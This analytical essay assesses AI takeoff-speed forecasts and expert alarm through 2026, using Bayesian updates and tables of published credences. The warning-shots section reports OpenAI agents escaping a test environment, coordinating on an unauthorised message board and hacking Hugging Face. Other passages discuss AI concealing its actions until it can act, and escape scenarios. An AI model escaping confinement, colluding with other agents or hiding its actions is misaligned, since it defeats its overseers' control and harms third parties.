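On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers, also signed, as did the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

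Governments responded in 2023. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release. On 30 October, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each founded an institute to test AI systems.

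But nobody paused. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not commit the company to waiting. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and released it in December. Musk, who had signed the letter, introduced his own AI company in July. President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025.

The May 2023 statement did only part of what a fire alarm does. Once the heads of three laboratories had signed it, researchers could talk about extinction in public without looking foolish, which is the social permission Yudkowsky thought people lacked. But it did not include a plan for what to do next or give any company reason to believe that its rivals would stop too.

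### The warning shots of 2026

Experts in AI safety distinguish fire alarms from warning shots. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* describes an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been a fire alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. There was no such agreement, and when AI won gold in 2025, the result settled a bet but changed few policies.

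The warning shot came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their confinement during a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). METR investigated the incident in August and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*).

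Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, weeks before the breakout, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. This shows that a company with good reason to watch for such behavior can overlook it, though it does not show that the company's staff were afraid of looking silly.

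OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported the next day that the company had called the incident a "warning shot" to the world. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the newest leading model by early December, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*. California sued the company over the attack in November.

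Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He opened by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, also quotes him as saying that the previous three to six months had brought roughly what one might expect shortly before something really bad. Hinton, who hosted the lectures, told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

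In his second lecture, Christiano called October's burst of mathematical results an "extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. He asked what would happen if machine learning made a similar leap. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it, as Scott (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*.

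A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if companies did not slow down. In early 2022 he had given transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040, which averages about 1.6% a year. Superintelligence is at least as hard to build as transformative AI, so his estimate for the coming year had risen about twentyfold. The 20-sided die is therefore a poor model of his forecasts, because he saw signs that made him expect the event sooner.

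He also said that companies should stop improving their training algorithms immediately, because their security was too weak to prevent theft. If a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but admitted that few people share his view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This resembles the problem in the smoke-filled room, where each person's willingness to act depends on what she believes about the others.

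Many people brought their forecasts forward that month, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also found many sceptics. At the end of November, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, debated Ege Erdil, one of the critics who had called stories of AI doom unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and did not expect full automation until about 2040. Yet Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that both considered the situation serious enough to need a sensible plan.

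### Two ways to score the prediction

If the prediction means that experts would not become widely alarmed before AGI, it failed in May 2023, when Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement. They are two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, rejected such fears, but alarm can be widespread without being unanimous. Yudkowsky had never quite predicted an absence of alarm, since he allowed that some sober people would become unnerved, but he was clearly wrong about who they would be.

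He wrote that no unmistakable sign, known to and agreed on by everyone, would let people act without worrying that they were too early. On this reading he has been right so far. The July break-in, the mathematics results and METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast all came within five months, and researchers still disagreed about what to do.

The essay's narrower forecasts had mixed results:

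| Forecast in 2017 | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI that seems smart in conversation will already be AGI | Chatbots conversed well from about 2023 and could not yet do most jobs | Wrong, on most definitions of AGI |
| Heads of major AI groups will still dismiss fears of extinction | Three of the most prominent signed the extinction statement | Mostly wrong |
| Even near the end, alarmed experts will say 10 or 15 years | Christiano gave one chance in three within a year | Too cautious |
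| Experts will keep disagreeing despite striking progress | Kokotajlo and Erdil differed by more than a factor of two | Right |
| No sign will produce agreement that it is time to act | None had | Right so far |

The successful forecast was also the easiest to get right, because it required only that some important people remain unconvinced, as they do on most public questions. It could still have been wrong. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to limit the chemicals responsible. An equally clear treaty on AI after the summer of 2026 would have proved Yudkowsky's forecast wrong.

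He had another reason to doubt that a later shock would help. He argued that a country careless enough to use nine-digit numbers as passwords for bank accounts will not become careful after thieves steal a hundred million of them, because a country that could react that well would not have made the mistake. But his own answer to Christiano contains a counterexample. He used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show that the world's response to an event can be far out of proportion to its response to a smaller one. An AI disaster that killed thousands might have a similar effect, even if a break-in at a software company did not.

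In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, his 2025 defence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Max Harms wrote that developers were already noticing "a steady trickle of red flags", but that these were not blatant enough to serve as a fire alarm or to make most of the people building AI change course. He wondered whether Collier expected the signs to become much more frightening at some point. They did in the summer of 2026, and most developers still carried on, which supports Harms. That was very recent, however, and governments took about half a year to respond to the 2023 pause letter, so a response may still come.

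### What alarm reveals about takeoff speed

Christiano expected people to be alarmed because AI was visibly transforming the economy. In 2023 and 2026, a chatbot, a break-in and a large number of proofs alarmed experts while world output grew at its usual rate. His prediction has therefore not come true in the form he gave it, so the alarm does not support slow takeoff on that basis. The prediction has not failed either, because AI that could raise growth to 50% a year does not exist yet.

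Alarm can also come before an abrupt change. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might soon be possible. The government set up a committee and spent $6,000 on materials. The warning did not make the threshold less sharp when Fermi's pile crossed it three years later. Harms makes the same point about AI, noting that in both AI 2027 and the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, developers have time to notice the danger, but AI still ends up out of control.

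Slow takeoff makes alarm more likely but does not guarantee it. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that AI in a slow takeoff would bring massive economic and technological changes well before it could threaten humanity's survival. Those changes would give people more to worry about. But if each system is only slightly more capable than the last, no release is an obvious point to stop, and people may get used to each change before the next.

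Suppose a reader thinks that widespread expert alarm without agreed action was 50% likely by now if takeoff will be abrupt, 65% likely if it will be fast and continuous, and 70% likely if it will be slow. If she began with credences of 30%, 40% and 30% in these three scenarios, she would now hold 24%, 42% and 34%. These likelihoods are guesses, but much larger differences between them would be hard to justify, because alarm depends at least as much on journalists, politicians and company heads as on how AI progress will unfold.

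Yudkowsky's simple story, in which outsiders see almost nothing until a secret project succeeds, should lose more credence than other versions of abrupt takeoff. It no longer fits a world where a board member of OpenAI's foundation publicly warns of imminent takeover. A small group with an unknown method could still surprise everyone, as Byrnes expects, but people would already be worried about AI.

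Future warnings may be harder to interpret. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing would behave well and wait, whereas one able to hide everything would act. If he is right, incidents like the July break-in could become rarer as AI becomes more dangerous. A year without such incidents would then be weak evidence of safety and no evidence that a takeoff would be slow.

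The content of Christiano's warning bears on takeoff speed more directly than the fact that he gave one. He is the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, yet he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. That would leave no time for a slow takeoff, so he put at least the same chance on a faster one. He also said there was "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth, but he expected it to come from the growing automation of AI research, which is the mechanism of fast continuous takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

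Christiano attributed his change of mind to the mathematics results and METR's finding about Anthropic. A reader who has already taken both into account should not change her credence in abrupt takeoff much further because this evidence frightened him.

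## How large the whole update is

Few people have given a numerical estimate of how strongly the gradual years count against abrupt takeoff. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, gave one in June 2025 in the comments on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes had written that most alignment researchers regard his scenario as somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified. Greenblatt didn't think anything had falsified it, but he thought the massive investment in AI counted against it, because a gradual view predicts such investment and the abrupt view predicts almost nothing about it. He put the likelihood ratio at about 2 to 1, which would make little difference to anyone who had been very confident.

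### Published credences

Greenblatt's own credence was about 3% for a narrow scenario. In it, a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He said he might go slightly higher out of deference to people who find it more likely.

Without the 2-to-1 update from the investment evidence, his 3% would be about 6%, so that evidence accounts for only about three percentage points. Going from even odds to 3% takes a factor of 32, or five 2-to-1 updates, and the investment evidence provides one of them. The other four come from his broader views. He expects a poor version of any technology to come before a good one, and developers to first reach each milestone by using a lot of computing power. He bases these views partly on experience with language models and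 partly on general beliefs he would hold anyway.

AI revenue has grown a lot since he wrote. By Christiano's revenue formula, the ratio against abrupt takeoff rose from 1.9 at the start of 2025 to 3.1 in the third quarter of 2026. That further factor of 1.6 would lower Greenblatt's 3% to about 2%.

Other published figures refer to broader events:

| Who and when | Event | Credence |
|---|---|---|
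| Christiano, 2021 | World output doubles in one year before it has doubled over four | 30% |
| Christiano, 2021 | The more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines | 10–20% |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2022 | World output doubles in one year before it has doubled over four | 31% |
| Christiano, later | World output doubles in one year before it has doubled over four | 40–50% |
| Christiano, later | A sudden leap | under 10% |
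| Greenblatt, 2025 | A jump worth two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research | 10% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Such a jump at any point before AI is far superhuman | 20% |

Christiano became more confident that takeoff would be fast, but less confident in the extreme scenario. That scenario made up between a third and two thirds of his credence in fast takeoff in 2021, and less than a quarter later. A fall from 20% to 10% implies a likelihood ratio of 2.25 against sudden leaps, and a fall from 15% to 10% implies 1.6. His update against sudden leaps was therefore about as large as the one Greenblatt recommends.

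Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus users gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 69% chance after his debate with Yudkowsky, about four points less than before. That shifts the odds toward Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.2. In a separate reader survey, on a scale from 1 for Christiano to 9 for Yudkowsky, the median answer moved from 5 to 7. The debate contained hardly any new data about AI, so arguments alone can move people about as far as some of the weaker evidence.

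Byrnes gives no percentage, but his central expectation in *Foom & Doom 1* is that a superintelligence will escape onto the internet in a world otherwise much like today's. That superintelligence would come from a new kind of AI, which he expects in perhaps five to 25 years.

### The same evidence, different starting points

The next table shows how four likelihood ratios against abrupt takeoff change different starting credences. A ratio of 1.25 suits a threshold model whose supporters expected trends to hold. Greenblatt's estimate is 2, the revenue calculation gives about 3, and ten fields without a jump give 12 if each field is a separate test.

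| Starting credence | 1.25 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 75% | 43% |
| 99% | 98.8% | 98% | 97% | 89% |

Readers who start with a middling credence in abrupt takeoff drop the most percentage points. If the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 against abrupt takeoff, a reader who started at 50% drops 25 points, while one who started at 90% drops 15 and still thinks abrupt takeoff is the most likely outcome. Bringing the second reader down to 10% would take a ratio of 81 to 1.

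Two readers who agree on a likelihood ratio stay equally far apart in odds after updating on it. If one starts at 10% and the other at 90%, their odds differ by a factor of 81 both before and after the evidence. Two people can therefore still disagree after years of shared evidence without either having ignored it.

### Why the factors do not multiply

Taking a high figure from each line of evidence can produce a very large update. Revenue gives a factor of 3.5, investment 2, a gradual trend perhaps 3, and the absence of jumps 12. Their product is 252, which would lower a reader's credence in abrupt takeoff from 50% to 0.4%.

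That calculation treats the four as separate discoveries, but they have common causes. Companies invest in AI because models keep improving. The investment pays for computing power, which improves the models further, and better models earn more revenue, which attracts more investment. The money also attracts so many researchers that few large improvements remain for anyone to find suddenly.

Suppose all four depend mainly on whether enlarging neural networks keeps working. Each has a 90% chance of turning out as gradualists hope if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. These percentages are the same under either hypothesis about takeoff. The chance that enlargement keeps working is 90% under the gradual hypothesis and 45% under the abrupt one.

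Any one favorable result then has a probability of 83% on the gradual view and 51.5% on the abrupt view, a ratio of 1.6. Treating the four results as independent raises that ratio to the fourth power, which gives about 6.7. But the probability that all four are favorable is 59% on the gradual view and 30% on the abrupt view, a ratio of only 2. A reader who began at even odds should therefore end with 33% credence in the abrupt view, not the 13% that the faulty calculation gives. More results of the same kind could never push the ratio above 2, because they only confirm that enlarging networks works.

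Evidence with a different cause adds something. The discovery that leading AI needs vast amounts of hardware provides evidence about small teams that revenue alone does not. METR's finding about the source of Anthropic's speed-up concerns how AI improves itself, which benchmark scores don't measure. Both findings still overlap with the other evidence, because they come from the success of the same kind of AI.

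Published credences are also not fully independent, because Christiano, Greenblatt and the Metaculus forecasters have read many of the same arguments, and some of them have read one another. Three similar estimates from them are much weaker evidence than similar estimates from three separate investigations.

### A range for each hypothesis

Suppose a reader in 2019 gave 30% to abrupt takeoff, 40% to fast continuous takeoff and 30% to slow takeoff. She split the 30% for abrupt takeoff equally among three versions of it. In one, a small group overtakes the world using known methods and little hardware, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. In another, a large company's AI crosses a threshold. In the last, someone discovers a new kind of AI, as Byrnes expects.

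The table compares how well each hypothesis predicted the record to December 2026. Each factor measures the evidence against a hypothesis relative to fast continuous takeoff. The weak, middle and strong readings use the three factors in order. Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Hypothesis | 2019 | Factors against | Weak reading | Middle reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
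| Abrupt: small group, known methods | 10% | 3, 8, 20 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Abrupt: threshold at a large company | 10% | 1.25, 2, 4 | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Abrupt: undiscovered kind of AI | 10% | 1, 1.25, 2 | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Fast continuous | 40% | 1, 1, 1 | 44% | 54% | 63% |
| Slow | 30% | 1, 1.5, 2 | 33% | 27% | 24% |

The factors are judgments, but each has some basis. Revenue alone counts against the small-group version by a factor of about 3.5, and AI's need for hardware raises that considerably. A large company crossing a threshold is compatible with high revenue and smooth trends, so the evidence counts against that version less. If Byrnes is right, progress in language models is almost no evidence about an undiscovered kind of AI, and Greenblatt's factor of 2 is a reasonable upper limit. Slow takeoff becomes less likely because AI has improved faster than supporters of that view expected,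 which leaves less time for the economy to change first.

Her credence in abrupt takeoff as a whole falls from 30% to between 13% and 23%. Its odds therefore fall by a factor of 1.4 to 3, although the evidence counts against one version by a factor of up to 20. On the middle reading, more than half of the remaining credence is in takeoff from an undiscovered kind of AI, so another year of gradual progress in language models would lower her credence less than the earlier years did.

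On the middle and strong readings, most of the probability lost by abrupt takeoff goes to fast continuous takeoff. Her credence that takeoff will last no more than about two years, whether abrupt or continuous, was 70% in 2019 and is now between 67% and 76%. Her lower credence in abrupt takeoff therefore gives a government little new information about how long it will have to react.

Christiano's recent warnings about automated AI research fit this pattern. In the interview that Mowshowitz discusses, Christiano says it is urgent to find out whether AI able to overthrow a government is three, six or 12 months away. Even the three-month case would start from AI that already earns over $100 billion a year, so it would not be an abrupt takeoff in the original sense.

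### How fast AI might cross the human range

The line between fast continuous and abrupt takeoff depends partly on what further increases in effective compute would bring once AI matches the best people, which the gradual years did not measure. Greenblatt (2025) considers this question in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* Greenblatt equates two years of AI progress with roughly a 400-fold increase in effective compute, or 20-fold a year.

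He measures the gain in standard deviations of human performance. About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average. He estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute currently improves a language model by about one standard deviation. He finds it plausible, though unlikely, that each tenfold increase will add four to six standard deviations when AI is near the level of general human ability. In that case, AI could pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks.

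In his comments on Go, he places a skilled player about two standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it. If general ability has a similar range, AI must improve by about 5.5 standard deviations to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. At 20-fold growth a year, that takes about four years if each tenfold increase adds one standard deviation, and about ten months if it adds five. If AI also makes progress ten times as fast, the ten-month estimate falls to one month.

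The same smooth growth in effective compute can lead to a slow takeoff or to something close to an abrupt one, depending on how much each further increase adds to AI ability.

### Should people have moved sooner?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about AI risk, noticed that people often become much more worried when a new AI comes out, even if they had expected it to be that good. He thinks many of them should have been more worried beforehand. Similarly, if someone in 2019 expected years of gradual progress and knew that it would reassure her, she had a reason to be less worried even then.

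A predictable change is not always a mistake, as Carlsmith points out, because a small chance of a large change in the other direction can balance it. But conservation of expected evidence does limit how far gradual progress can lower a credence in abrupt takeoff. Suppose a reader held a credence p and thought the record that followed had a probability q. Had the record been different, her credence could at most have risen to 100%. Since her expected credence must equal p, her new credence has to be at least

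(p − (1 − q)) ÷ q

A forecaster who in 2019 gave abrupt takeoff a 30% chance and was 90% sure that progress would stay gradual until 2026 can't consistently end below 22% after seeing that gradual progress. If those seven years persuade her that 10% is right, her credence in 2019 should have been at most 19% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100%). Someone who thought in 2019 that gradual progress was only 50% likely could fall from 30% to almost nothing, because seeing it would have been much more surprising.

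Believers in abrupt takeoff who expected trends to hold were therefore right to lower their credence only a little. The same limit applies to critics who say they expected the gradual years and that those years refuted abrupt takeoff. Both claims can be true only if these critics already thought abrupt takeoff unlikely, so their credence could fall only slightly further.

Carlsmith gives a simpler rule for increases in credence, which is that people should assign at most a one-in-x chance to their credence ever growing x-fold. Someone whose credence is 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 10%. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will report a sudden leap, and such a report would raise her credence to 10%, then 1% is too low.

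Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November 2026, when forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's study of Anthropic. He thinks many of them were making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. He is partly right, but the companies had an interest in sounding impressive, and METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. An outside measurement could reasonably lead someone who had discounted the companies' claims to update.

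Credence in a danger can even rise predictably while all the evidence about its nature is reassuring. In an example that Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign only if there is no waterfall. The passengers should expect to see no sign, and if they see none, their estimate should rise to 10%.

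Abrupt takeoff can work the same way. Suppose someone in 2019 gave a 50% chance that any takeoff would happen by 2050 and a 30% chance that it would be abrupt if it did, for a combined 15%. By 2026 she might put these at 95% and 19%, for a combined 18%. Her credence in an abrupt takeoff by 2050 has risen, even though she now thinks a takeoff is less likely to be abrupt. If she tracked only the combined figure, she might think that the gradual years had taught her nothing.

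### Disagreements that data could settle, and others

Some of the remaining disagreement is about likelihoods. Christiano and Byrnes disagree about how much revenue a believer in abrupt takeoff should have expected AI to earn. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how often his view implied early jumps. Stating more carefully what each side expected could narrow these disputes, but their likelihoods rarely differ by more than a factor of three or four.

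The disputes about priors are larger, and benchmark results hardly affect them. One is about how many separate discoveries a brain-like AI needs. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that evolution works by small steps, each useful in itself, so the brain's learning method must combine many innovations. If there are 20, the first few should produce a weak AI, and the rest should take a lot more work. The commenter admitted that a single innovation might supply most of the value.

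Another commenter answered that copying a finished design may not produce gradual progress. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replied that his claim covers only the period after the new AI can do impressive things that language models can't. By then, he thinks, nearly everything essential will be there. Deciding between these views requires a better understanding of the brain, which another year of smooth scores for language models will not provide.

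Another difficulty with Christiano's rule that crowded fields progress gradually is deciding what counts as a field. A critic pointed out in 2021 that few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, though balloons and airships had made flight in general fairly crowded. After an abrupt takeoff, a defender of the rule could similarly say that the decisive technology had been its own uncrowded field. Christiano answered that he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at any task people care about a lot, even one as broad as making money. He thinks a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in important areas it attracts attention and money well before it catches up. This makes the rule testable, but there may be no decisive test before takeoff.

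How to extend a smooth record also depends partly on priors. Astral Codex Ten compares it to crossing a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles. The essay argues that even if there have been three cliffs along the way, it takes a lot of evidence to show that a larger one lies just one mile out of sight. That is right about the next mile, but the dispute about takeoff covers all the ground between today's AI and far superhuman AI. If cliffs occur at random at a rate of three per thousand miles, there is a 78% chance of meeting at least one in the next 500, though it would probably not be larger than all the earlier ones. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is near should therefore expect fewer jumps on the way than someone who thinks it is far off.

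People who share most of their evidence can still disagree by more than the years of gradual progress should shift their credence. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil don't consider their disagreement about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 huge, but their odds differ by a factor of more than four.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differing definitions. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts that safety researchers should rely on less, because they are unclear and people define them differently. Greenblatt's credence varies widely with the definition. From the same evidence, he gave 3% to a two-week takeoff by a small team and 20% to a two-year jump at some point before far superhuman AI, an eightfold difference in odds.
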